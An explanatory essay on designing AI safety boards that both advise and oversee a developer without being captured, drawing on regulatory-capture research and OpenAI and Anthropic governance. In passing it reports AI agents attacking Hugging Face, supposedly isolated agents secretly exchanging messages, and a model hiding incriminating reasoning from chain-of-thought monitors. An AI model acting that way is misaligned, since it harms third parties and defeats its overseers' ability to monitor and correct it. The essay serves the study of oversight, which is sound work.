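# Designing AI safety boards that advise and oversee a developer without being captured

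## What AI safety boards are and why they are given two jobs

An AI safety board is a standing body that advises an AI developer on its safety decisions, oversees those decisions, or both. These decisions include which dangers to test a model for, which safeguards to build and whether to release the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models, each have more than one such body. The bodies differ a good deal in legal form and power, and several both advise and oversee.

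Suppose a developer is working on a model that could help someone carry out cyberattacks. In March it asks its safety board how to limit the risk. The board recommends a monitor, a program that scans users' requests and blocks the dangerous ones. This is expert advice, which the developer may decline, but it accepts and builds the monitor. In June the model is ready, and the same board must judge whether the monitor is good enough for the model to be released. This is oversight, in which the board checks the developer's conduct and can demand changes, a delay or an answer.

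Suppose the June tests show that the monitor misses one attack in five. A board new to the monitor could report the figure and ask for something better, but this board has to report that its own recommendation fell short, after the developer spent three months carrying it out. This is self-review, which means judging work that one helped to design or recommended. The problem begins when the developer accepts the March advice, however honest the members are.

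An overseer is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the body it oversees instead of the interests it exists to protect. The board would be heading towards capture if it approved the monitor in June because the developer wanted to ship, and then approved the next one for the same reason. A single lenient judgement is weak evidence of capture, since the members may have made a mistake. Self-review probably makes capture easier, but a board can still judge its own work harshly.

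### Directors and their duties

Some safety boards sit inside a company's board of directors or choose its members. Directors appoint and supervise the chief executive. They owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty on behalf of the company and its stockholders. In an ordinary corporation, only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic pointed this out when it introduced its own governance structure in 2023, and concluded that all the main accountability mechanisms push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.

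An independent director has no job in the company's management and no other tie to the company close enough to sway their judgement. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is Anthropic's lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Independent directors still owe the ordinary fiduciary duties, so their independence does not by itself make them responsible for protecting public safety.

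A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned share offering, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must also consider the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the PBC structure lets directors act in the public's interest but gives the public no way to hold them accountable for doing so. A safety board with real authority is one way to provide that accountability.

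### Five forms of safety board

The form of a board goes a long way towards settling who picks its members and whether anyone has to obey them.

A **management committee** is made up of people the company's executives choose. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before release. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for severe risks, the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, names its chair and makes every final decision. Leadership doesn't have to follow the group's recommendations and may decide without it. The group also oversees whether the company follows the framework, so it holds both jobs but has only an adviser's powers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI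 was rewriting these rules by August 2026, after its AI agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) kept a loosely defined place for the group, stating that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with it.

A **committee of directors** shares the standing of the board it belongs to. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's operating company. The Foundation chooses the committee's members from among its own directors. Fortune (2025) reported that the SSC has the authority to halt a release, so its decisions can be binding.

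A **trust that elects directors** oversees a company indirectly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects and removes a majority of the company's directors, and its choices are binding. The trustees also give the directors and the company's leadership non-binding advice on critical decisions. Existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when the economist Ben Bernanke joined. It is debatable whether the LTBT is a safety board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The LTBT fits the definition used here because its advice covers the risks of AI, but it is less directly involved in any particular release than the SSC is.

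An **outside council** is a group of experts who keep their jobs elsewhere. Of the five examples, OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI comes closest to being purely advisory. OpenAI picked its members, who study subjects such as mental health and child development, and their views do not bind the company. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

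A safety board can be a **separate legal entity** that deals with the company by contract. The best-known case is Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier note in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, who appoint the board's members. The Oversight Board rules on posts, not on the release of AI models, so it is more an example of this legal form than an AI safety board.

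These categories overlap in some cases. The SSC, for instance, is a committee of directors, but they are directors of a charity that is legally distinct from the company whose models they oversee.

### Why developers combine the jobs

Few people can do this work. Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC in September 2026, researches alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2023 he was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's LTBT, and he later went to work on model evaluation for the US government. He keeps his government post, but the OpenAI Foundation disclosed that he will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His appointment to the SSC therefore leaves the government with one fewer specialist to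 evaluate models. A developer that wanted separate panels to advise and to judge, with no shared members, would need to find two sets of such people.

The scarcity argument is strongest for technical advice, such as how to build the monitor in the example, but oversight also draws on skills that are easier to find. KSL reported that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. People like these may know how to press management for an answer without being able to design a safeguard. So a shortage of alignment researchers helps explain why those researchers are given both jobs, but it is a weaker reason for making every overseer an adviser.

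The need for secrecy is another reason to give one board both jobs. A board that judges a release may need to see unreleased models, unfixed security holes or test results that would help someone build a weapon. Schuett and colleagues point out that some such information could do harm merely by spreading. Each additional reader adds risk, and a board that already has the information because it advises the developer can take on oversight without adding readers.

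A developer can tightly restrict what outside overseers see. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors" of its safety claims. They are not a standing board, but they need much the same access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told a reporter that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to further employees and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Some of this caution is surely justified, but the developer still decides who may know enough to judge it. An overseer that relies on the developer for its facts has an information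 dependence that also serving as an adviser does not remove.

Perhaps the best reason for developers to have a board both advise and oversee them is that it can raise problems early. A warning at a meeting in March could prevent a veto in June, which would waste months of work and might come when customers are already waiting. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend long-term investments that upcoming models will need, well before it reviews any of those models. When it finds a safeguard too weak, it can propose additional safeguards or different conditions of release. OpenAI similarly consulted some members of its well-being council on which parental controls to build first. Developers are probably also more likely to follow early advice from the people who will judge the result, since ignoring them is risky.

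Members of AI safety boards may see no tension between advising a developer and overseeing it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described the SSC's role as overseeing risk management and, in the same sentence, hoped to provide "expertise and assistance". Oversight and assistance are both useful to a developer that wants to be safe.

### The danger in combining them

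Advising a developer and overseeing it require different relationships. To give good advice, the board needs engineers to show it unfinished work and admit what worries them, which they will do more readily with a colleague than with an inspector. But the board also needs enough distance to say no to those same engineers when it oversees their work. A board that wants engineers to keep confiding in it therefore has a reason to be lenient, because they may tell it less after it has been strict.

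Giving advice can also make it harder for a board to criticize the developer later. If the developer follows a recommendation exactly and the board then complains about the result, the developer can fairly answer that it did what the board asked. The board must then contradict its own advice or drop the complaint. Formal procedure can strengthen this effect. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, OpenAI documents why a model's remaining risk is acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts. If the group later checks the company's reasoning, it is partly checking its own contribution.

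Schuett and colleagues also worry that when a board helps to assess risks, other teams may rely on its work and assess those risks less thoroughly themselves. In the example, the engineers might test the monitor lightly because the board had proposed it, while the board assumed that the engineers had tested it properly. That would leave fewer people to catch an error made in March before the June release.

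Describing bodies with different powers as "oversight" also makes it hard for people further from the company to tell who could have stopped a bad decision and did not. After OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council together because "you hold oversight responsibility for safety". Yet the SSC can halt a release, while the company's leadership could, under the 2025 rules, go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group. The researchers may have known this and simply wanted every relevant body to read the letter.

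### Where the literature starts

The usual starting point for designing such a body is the 2023 paper by Schuett and colleagues. A whitepaper from the consultancy Accenture came earlier, but they found it short on both breadth and depth. They write about "ethics boards", meaning collective bodies that promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and ask how each feature of a board would affect its ability to reduce risk. They were responding partly to failures, among them an outside council that Google closed a week after announcing it. They break the design into five choices:

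1. **Responsibilities.** The board could advise the directors, oversee model releases and research publications, support risk assessments, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethics principles, or serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.
2. **Legal structure.** An external board is more independent of the company, while an internal one finds it easier to get information.
3. **Membership.** This covers how people join and leave, how many there are, what expertise they bring, how much time they give and what they earn.
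4. **Decisions.** The company has to settle how the board votes and whether it must follow the result.
5. **Resources.** The board may need money, information and outside expertise of its own.

The list is still a good checklist, and most arguments about particular boards fall under one of its headings. It is much less useful on dual roles. Schuett and colleagues observe that a board could have more than one responsibility, but they do not develop the point. They suggest that a board might review the company's risk management "instead of or in addition to" supporting particular risk assessments. A board that did both would be reviewing a process it had taken part in. They warn that such a review takes time and skills that a part-time board may lack, but they do not discuss the conflict between the two tasks.

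When they discuss independence, they focus mainly on the company's power over the board through funding, appointments and removals. Those problems are serious, but fixing them would not solve the one in the example. Even if the board had its own money and the developer could not remove its members, it would still be assessing in June the monitor it recommended in March.

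## How a safety board comes to serve the developer it oversees

A board can end up reviewing its own advice without the developer doing anything to cause it. The other main ways a board is captured depend on things the developer controls: members' pay and future jobs, their appointments, the information they receive, the people they spend time with and the agenda of their meetings.

A designer should list the risks on each route before drafting the board's charter, the document that sets out its purpose and powers. It is easier to write a good appointment rule after working out how appointments could go wrong than to find the flaw in a rule that the developer's lawyers have already approved. Five steps will produce the list:

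1. Write down whom the board exists to protect, and the decisions on which their interests and the developer's may differ. Release dates and the disclosure of accidents will usually be among them.
2. List everything that members will get from the developer, including facts and friendly colleagues as well as money.
3. For each item, complete the sentence "An honest member might go easy on the developer because…".
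4. Choose a warning sign that someone could notice before a bad decision, and decide who will look for it.
5. Choose a safeguard that weakens that particular influence, and write down what it will cost.

The third step keeps the list from covering only bribery, which is easy to imagine but probably rare. The safeguards' drawbacks matter because one safeguard can weaken another. For example, forbidding members to socialise with the developer's engineers would limit friendships but make the board more dependent on official reports. Developers usually set up their own boards, so somebody outside the company should go through the list too.

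### Money and future jobs

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of how regulation comes to serve the industry it regulates in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Suppose a rule costs each consumer a few dollars and earns each producer millions. The producers are few, they know what is at stake and they can organise. They can then lobby politicians and offer them campaign money and jobs after they leave office, according to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication. Stigler concluded that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, with this line as the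 prime example.

A safety board faces a lopsided version of the same contest. The developer knows what a month's delay will cost it, while the people a dangerous model might harm do not know they are the ones at risk and have no one representing them at the meeting. But the developer wants something different from Stigler's producers, who often sought rules that kept competitors out. A board that oversees only one company cannot provide such rules, but it can treat the company leniently and reassure outsiders.

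An overseer that reassures the public may be very useful to the company it oversees. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that established the commission regulating railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of early capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it records only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, not what the commission did.

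*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) presents a mathematical model of an overseer that a firm might pay to keep quiet. In the model, Congress relies on a supervising agency to learn about the firm's costs. The agency sometimes finds evidence that those costs are low. It can report the evidence or pretend to have found nothing, but it cannot forge any. If Congress stays ignorant, it pays the firm too much, so the firm would give up part of that gain to keep the agency silent.

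A simplified version of the reasoning fits on one line. Let *R* be the value of silence to the firm, and let *k* be the benefit that reaches the supervisor from each dollar the firm spends on buying it. Favours are risky and awkward to deliver, so *k* is less than 1. The firm's best offer is then worth *kR* to the supervisor. A purely selfish supervisor will report the truth only if the reward for doing so, *w*, is at least as large:

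*w* ≥ *kR*

Suppose a delay in June would cost the developer $50 million, and a promised job gives the member 10 cents of benefit for each dollar the developer spends (*k*). The offer is then worth up to $5 million to the member, and no safety board pays its members that much for reporting a problem. A cooling-off period, a fixed time during which a member may not take a job with the developer, might cut *k* to one cent and the offer's maximum value to $500,000. Some members would value their reputations at more than that. Laffont and Tirole propose reducing the firm's stake, *R*. A developer could do this by releasing a model in stages, so that a critical report delays only part of the launch.

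Real board members have consciences, and few developers would make such an offer. The inequality is still useful for comparing safeguards, because it shows that a ban on future jobs can achieve more than a rise in pay. Members' shares in the developer deserve the same scrutiny, since they lose value if a delay upsets investors, even if nobody offers the members anything. The early signs are fairly easy to look for, such as a member discussing a job with the developer or depending on it for a growing part of their income. Fixed pay from a fund that the developer cannot cut off would help reduce that dependence, though the developer would have to put in the money in advance.

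### Control of appointments

Company auditors work under a similar pressure. The organisations they audit hire them, pay them and can fire them, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out. Even an honest auditor may know that the client will decide on next year's contract. A safety board member with a one-year term is in much the same position each time the developer considers renewing it.

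The choice of members can matter more than the threat of removal. Suppose fifty people are qualified to serve on a board of five, and ten of them already believe the developer's models pose little danger. If the developer picks five of those ten, it will never need to pressure them, because they will sincerely approve its releases. No investigation of their conduct will find anything improper.

A designer can check whether the developer is filtering out critics by recording which candidates it turns down and how soon members leave after voting against it. If most of the members who leave are dissenters, something is probably wrong. The usual remedy is to have someone else appoint members, fix the length of their terms, and allow removal only for causes listed in advance. Some experimental evidence supports changing who appoints and pays overseers. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of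 Gujarat reported more truthfully when the factories they inspected no longer appointed or paid them.

Letting a board choose its own new members keeps the developer from choosing them, but the board can end up as a group of like-minded friends. Long terms with no renewal also have a drawback, because the board loses people just as they have learned how the developer works.

### Information dependence

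In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm has to pay the supervisor to hide the supervisor's findings. A developer can often keep its board uninformed without paying anyone. If its own staff run the tests on the monitor, the developer can leave out an awkward test or send the board a summary that reports the failures only as an average. The members then approve a release in good faith, not knowing that the monitor misses one attack in five.

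Laffont and Tirole found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from a lawmaker's ignorance than when it benefits from the truth coming out, because evidence is easier to hide than to invent. A developer that wants to hide a weak safeguard from the board therefore has an advantage over an outside critic who wants to make the safeguard look worse than it is.

Too much information can have a similar effect. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described "information capture", in which companies exploit an agency's duty to consider every submission by burying the agency in complicated material. A developer could do this to a part-time board by sending 900 pages the evening before a vote. The members would have all the information but would still have to rely on the developer's summary.

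Capture is a worse problem in AI than in slower-moving industries. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that encourage capture, and finds all of them in AI. It adds that policymakers who recognise how little they know turn for help to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. Expert board members are less exposed to this than legislators because they can spot a badly designed test, but they still cannot assess results they haven't been shown.

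Learning about an incident from the newspapers is an early warning that a board is being captured. Board papers that arrive late and requests that go unanswered are less obvious signs. The safeguards are a right to the raw test results, contact with employees whom management has not selected, and money to commission separate tests. Each safeguard gives more people access to dangerous details, so the board will need its own security rules.

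### Shared outlook and friendship

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, US bank regulators repeatedly adopted policies the banks wanted, and many regulators seem to have believed those policies were good for the public. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) proposes three influences through which an industry could win over officials who were neither taking bribes nor simply following the best argument. Regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they see as members of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status) and people in their social circle (relationships).

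Kwak's evidence for each influence comes from experiments outside regulation. Swiss army officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another study, researchers awarded "stars" to some participants, supposedly for their scores in a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random, and other players then offered those participants more money in a bargaining game. Supermarket cashiers adjusted their speed to that of colleagues who could watch them from behind, but not if they rarely shared a shift.

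He also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank. One of the bank's executives introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, mistaking him for one of the visitors. The employee corrected him, saying, "No, I'm one of you."

Safety boards seem likely to have this problem, because the people who understand advanced AI have often studied together or worked for the same few companies. A member who used to share an office with the developer's engineers may identify with them more than with outside critics. Kwak expects such influences to matter most when a question is complicated and the overseer has little time for it, as is often true when a part-time board decides on a new model. Group loyalty can also make an overseer stricter. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff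 often join because they want to protect the environment. A board might benefit in the same way from members who have spent their careers preventing accidents.

None of these experiments shows that friendship changed a regulator's decision. The bank regulators may simply have found the case for free markets convincing, as many economists did. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes, and that it is hard to get data on, for example, whose children go to school together.

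In the spring of 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, invited the finance professor David Beim to study systemic risk, as Beim (2014) told the US Senate. The New York Fed supervises some of the largest American banks, and Dudley wanted to know why it had failed to prevent the financial crisis. He gave Beim unlimited access on the condition that the results stayed secret. Beim interviewed dozens of employees and concluded that the greatest obstacle to good supervision was the New York Fed's own culture. According to an account by the news organisation ProPublica, reprinted by PropertyCasualty360 (2014), he found the institution too deferential to the banks. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often watered down their findings by forcing them into a consensus.

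New York Fed officials asked Beim to remove the term "regulatory capture" from his report. ICBA, the trade association of small banks, repeated this detail in *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014). It had long complained that regulators favoured bigger banks.

The study's strength is its access, which few outsiders get. But it covers one institution and relies on what employees said after a disaster that they had to explain. It doesn't compare the institution with a less deferential regulator or measure how many decisions deference changed. For the designer of a safety board, the most useful finding is that deference took hold in an institution with far more legal power than a private board could have, so adding powers to a charter will not make members willing to use them.

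The chair of a five-member board can water down members' opinions by merging them into one, just as effectively as layers of bosses would. An early sign is a final report that is milder than the members' notes. Members may also begin to describe criticism of the developer as unhelpful. Recording each member's view before the discussion would preserve the sharper views. Some members should also come from outside the AI field, though they will need more time to learn the technical material.

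### Self-review

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for a process in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their knowledge. If this is right, a board member could sincerely promise to judge their own advice objectively and still fail to do so.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people can switch from one role to another. They first gave 139 professional auditors, all from one large US firm, five accounting cases with no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. Their own valuations also favoured the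 company, but that difference was not statistically significant. The assigned role influenced their judgement but did not determine it, since they still rejected most of the accounts.

Two laboratory experiments, with 112 people in each, more closely resembled the position of a board that advises first and judges later. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their own side on the price. They then estimated the company's value, knowing that only the experimenter would see the figure, and earned a bonus if their estimate was close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on.

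| | Sellers' agents | Buyers' agents | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment that varied pay | $17.6 million | $9.8 million | $14 million |
| Experiment that varied acquaintance | $16.5 million | $11.3 million | $14 million |

The agents knew that their role had affected them, but they underestimated how much. In the experiment on pay, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's. The size of the bias did not differ significantly between agents on a fixed fee and agents who earned more if their side did well. Nor did it differ significantly between agents who had spent a few minutes getting to know their clients and those who had not. This is weak evidence that money and friendship are harmless, because each experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six conditions, and a short chat is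 very different from a ten-year friendship.

These agents had a side to argue for, but a board that recommends a monitor in March has not taken on the job of arguing for a release, so the bias might be smaller on a board. However, Moore and colleagues acknowledge that participants may just have wanted their private estimates to match what they had already said in public, and they suspect that working professionals would feel this even more strongly. That is similar to the worry about self-review. The participants also faced no penalty for fraud, whereas board members have reputations to lose. These figures don't measure how often a board would give lenient approvals, but they are a good reason not to accept a promise of objectivity as a safeguard.

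Lowered standards can be a sign that board members are defending their own idea. For example, they might say in March that a monitor they proposed should catch 95% of attacks, then argue in June that 80% is respectable for a first version. Writing down the passing score in advance makes such a change visible. A stronger remedy is to have people who took no part in the advice judge the result, but this requires more experts.

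### Control of the agenda

A board can reach a fair decision on every question put to it and still never consider the most important one. Suppose a board meets to decide which conditions should apply to a model's release. The members may spend three hours improving the conditions without discussing whether to release the model at all. Or they may carefully examine every public release and never learn that the developer has been using a more dangerous model internally for months.

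Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how industry could capture AI policy in the United States. They named agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence (15 experts), followed by advocacy (13), the capture of academics (10), information management (9), media capture (7), and cultural capture through status (7).

These figures show how many experts raised each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works, and 17 interviews are too few to read much into the gap between nine and seven. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for signs of industry influence in news coverage of major AI events. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares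 the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles can reveal public campaigns but rarely show what happened in private meetings.

Both studies are about public policy, and some of the channels apply to a private board better than others. Agenda-setting applies easily, since the developer usually knows which decisions are coming months before the board does. The capture of academics could matter if a board member's laboratory depends on the developer's grants. The media matter less to a board that meets in private.

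Setting the agenda also means deciding whom the board spends time with. Kwak cites a 2011 estimate by the chair of a US financial regulator that more than 90% of the agency's 475 recent meetings had been with larger institutions or corporations. A safety board that hears from the developer every month and from the developer's critics once a year has a similar imbalance. Another early sign of capture is that topics members keep raising are repeatedly postponed. Members should be able to add items, call meetings and invite outsiders, and the person who writes the agenda should work for the board. The developer will then lose some control over its timetable.

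### When influence amounts to capture

A board that agrees with the developer ten times in a row may have fallen under its influence, or it may be overseeing a careful company. Carpenter and Moss, who think that scholars have been much too quick to allege capture, propose a demanding test. Anyone making the charge should do three things:

- offer an account of the public interest that others could challenge and show to be wrong;
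- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Their definition also requires the shift to be consistent or repeated. A motive is not enough, and neither is a benefit to the industry, which can also come from good regulation or an honest mistake.

The test was written for governments, but a board's charter can serve as the account of the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter similarly proposed judging regulators against the intent of the laws they administer. Suppose the charter requires a monitor to catch 95% of test attacks, and the board approves three monitors in succession that catch about 80%. This would be evidence of a shift, but it would not show that the developer caused it, since the members might have decided that 95% was unrealistic.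 A message from an executive telling staff to hold back the worst results until after the vote would be strong but not conclusive evidence that the developer was responsible.

Carpenter and Moss's standard is difficult to apply to a private board for two reasons. The developer may have written the board's charter, and if it demands very little, the board has almost nothing to shift away from. Evidence of intent is also likely to be in company messages that outsiders cannot read. Carpenter and Moss accept missing some real cases because they consider false accusations more common.

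That standard is sensible for accusing a board of capture, but too high for deciding whether to improve one. When members defer to the developer out of friendship, the public is at as much risk as if the developer had planned it. A designer who sees a plausible way for capture to happen and an early sign of it can add a safeguard, if it is not too expensive, and reserve the word "captured" for cases with stronger evidence.

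Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which leaves the public better off than it would be without the regulation, from strong capture, which leaves it worse off. A lenient safety board that stops one bad release in three is probably worth having. But it could do net harm if its approval gives governments and customers the kind of reassurance that Olney valued and they relax their own checks as a result.

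### A risk table for a board of five

Suppose the developer of the cyberattack monitor has a five-member board with the power to delay a release. A retired aviation safety official chairs it. The other members are a professor whose laboratory gets a third of its funding from the developer, a security researcher who proposed the monitor in March, an engineer who is a close friend of the developer's head of research, and a public health lawyer. The chief executive appoints all five to one-year terms that he can renew. A company employee writes the agenda, and the developer's staff run every test.

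The ratings below are rough judgements of how many members each risk affects and how hard it would be to notice. Information dependence rates high on both. The professor's funding is a serious conflict of interest, but it affects one vote in five and is easy to disclose.

| Route | How it could affect this board | Early sign | Safeguard | Main cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and future jobs | The professor fears losing a third of the laboratory's budget | The developer delays a grant after a critical vote | Replace the grant, or keep the professor out of release votes; cooling-off period for all members | The laboratory may lose money; the board may lose a vote | Medium |
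| Control of appointments | All five need the chief executive's approval every year | Members who dissent do not return | An outside body appoints members for fixed terms | The developer cannot quickly replace a poor member | High |
| Information dependence | The board sees only the tests that the developer chooses to run and report | Papers arrive the night before a vote | Raw results two weeks ahead; a budget for outside tests | Slower releases and a greater risk of leaks | High |
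| Shared outlook and friendship | The engineer trusts the head of research and vouches for the team | The final report is milder than members' first notes | Members write down their views before they meet; the engineer discloses the friendship | More paperwork and some awkwardness | Medium |
| Self-review | The security researcher defends the monitor, and the others had endorsed it | Members start calling an 80% catch rate acceptable | Set the passing score in March; an outside expert assesses the monitor in June | The developer must find and pay another expert | High |
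| Control of the agenda | The company employee leaves internal use of the model off the agenda | The lawyer asks about it at three meetings and gets no discussion | The chair sets the agenda, and any two members can add an item | Longer meetings | Medium |

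## Deciding which advisory and oversight tasks one board can hold

Assigning advice and oversight to different people would reduce self-review, one of the three high risks in the table above. But it could worsen information dependence if the developer confides only in its advisers. A designer therefore has to work out what the developer will tell each body, as well as who will judge whose work.

### Why a tough board may hear less

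Economists have studied this problem in ordinary companies, whose directors both advise the chief executive and monitor them. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a mathematical model of a chief executive who must decide how much to tell the board. The argument has five steps:

1. The chief executive knows something about a project that the directors don't, and chooses whether to share it.
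2. Directors who know more give better advice, which makes the project more valuable.
3. Directors who know more also monitor more closely and may overrule the chief executive, who wants to stay in control.
4. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so it is riskier to share the same facts with it.
5. If the risk outweighs the value of the advice, the chief executive keeps quiet. The board then has less to go on in both of its jobs.

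Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can be the best one for stockholders. Such a board may do better because management tells it more, even if its directors are no wiser than others.

The paper also compares companies that have one board with companies that have two, such as large German companies, where a supervisory board oversees a management board. On a single board, making the directors tougher puts their advice at risk. If the chief executive can instead confide in an adviser who cannot overrule them, the overseers can be as tough as they like without harming the advice. But the chief executive then gains nothing by talking to the overseers. By this reasoning, separation protects advice better than it protects oversight, unless the overseers have their own way of getting the facts.

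### A simplified example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a safety board's advice on the cyberattack monitor is worth 10 to the developer, and an intervention, such as an order to rebuild the monitor, costs it 40. If the developer hides its test results, it gets no advice and the board has no grounds to intervene. If it shares them, it gains 10 but runs a risk *p* of losing 40. It will share voluntarily only if the expected loss is smaller than the gain:

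40*p* < 10, so *p* < 25%

| Chance that an informed board intervenes | Expected cost of intervention | Developer's net gain from sharing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 6 | Shares |
| 25% | 10 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 50% | 20 | −10 | Hides |

The 50% board never sees the results, so it never intervenes. The 10% board sees them every time and intervenes in one release out of ten, so the gentler board is the more active overseer. A designer would still hardly want to settle for it, because if half the releases deserve an intervention, the 10% board misses most of them.

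A duty to disclose changes the developer's incentives. Suppose the developer must give the board its results and pays a penalty if the board discovers that it has hidden them. Sharing with the 50% board leaves the developer 10 worse off on balance, so it will share only if the expected penalty for hiding is more than 10. If the board would discover only one concealment in five, the actual penalty must exceed 50, which is more than the developer would lose from the intervention itself.

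The board could also discourage the developer from hiding data by holding up releases when it lacks the facts. If an uninformed board intervenes more than 25% of the time, a developer that hides data loses more than 10 on average, and it does better to share even with the 50% board. Something like this may already happen at OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee's requests for more data had often delayed a model. A developer that expects such delays has a reason to send the data early.

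The example treats sharing as all or nothing, but a real developer can withhold only its worst results, or send everything too late to be useful. A disclosure duty therefore has to specify which documents the developer owes the board and when they are due. The example also leaves out the harm a bad release does to the public, which the developer does not count in its calculation.

### Where AI companies may not fit the model

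The model assumes that the directors' advice is worth having. A leading AI developer employs many specialists, so it may learn little about monitors from a part-time board. If the advice in the example were worth only 1, the developer would stop sharing once the chance of intervention reached 2.5%, and even a very friendly board would hear almost nothing. The model fits better when directors know something the developer doesn't, such as how laboratories handle dangerous viruses.

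It also assumes that the chief executive has the information and is deciding whether to pass it on. According to Not For Private Gain, one OpenAI team noticed as early as May, before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but the team did not grasp what it meant. Neither friendliness nor a penalty would have led executives to report a danger nobody had recognised. An overseer who could examine the agents' activity directly might have had a better chance of recognising it.

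The board may also have sources of information other than the chief executive. Employees can tell it what management leaves out, so being tough on management is less likely to leave the board uninformed. But employees have to feel safe enough to talk. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak.

*Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius and Meng, 2010) models boards that do both jobs. In the model, a powerful chief executive who nominates the directors may want more monitoring than the stockholders do. Rules that strengthen the board's monitoring role can then do harm in the companies where management is hardest to control. A developer's enthusiasm for a strict board therefore does not prove that the board is well designed.

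In their model, chief executives can also entrench themselves by choosing complex projects, which give them a bigger information advantage over the board. AI projects can become harder to inspect even if nobody intends it. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted this in order to weaken its overseers. But a board that could follow one model's tests may need new expertise for the next model's.

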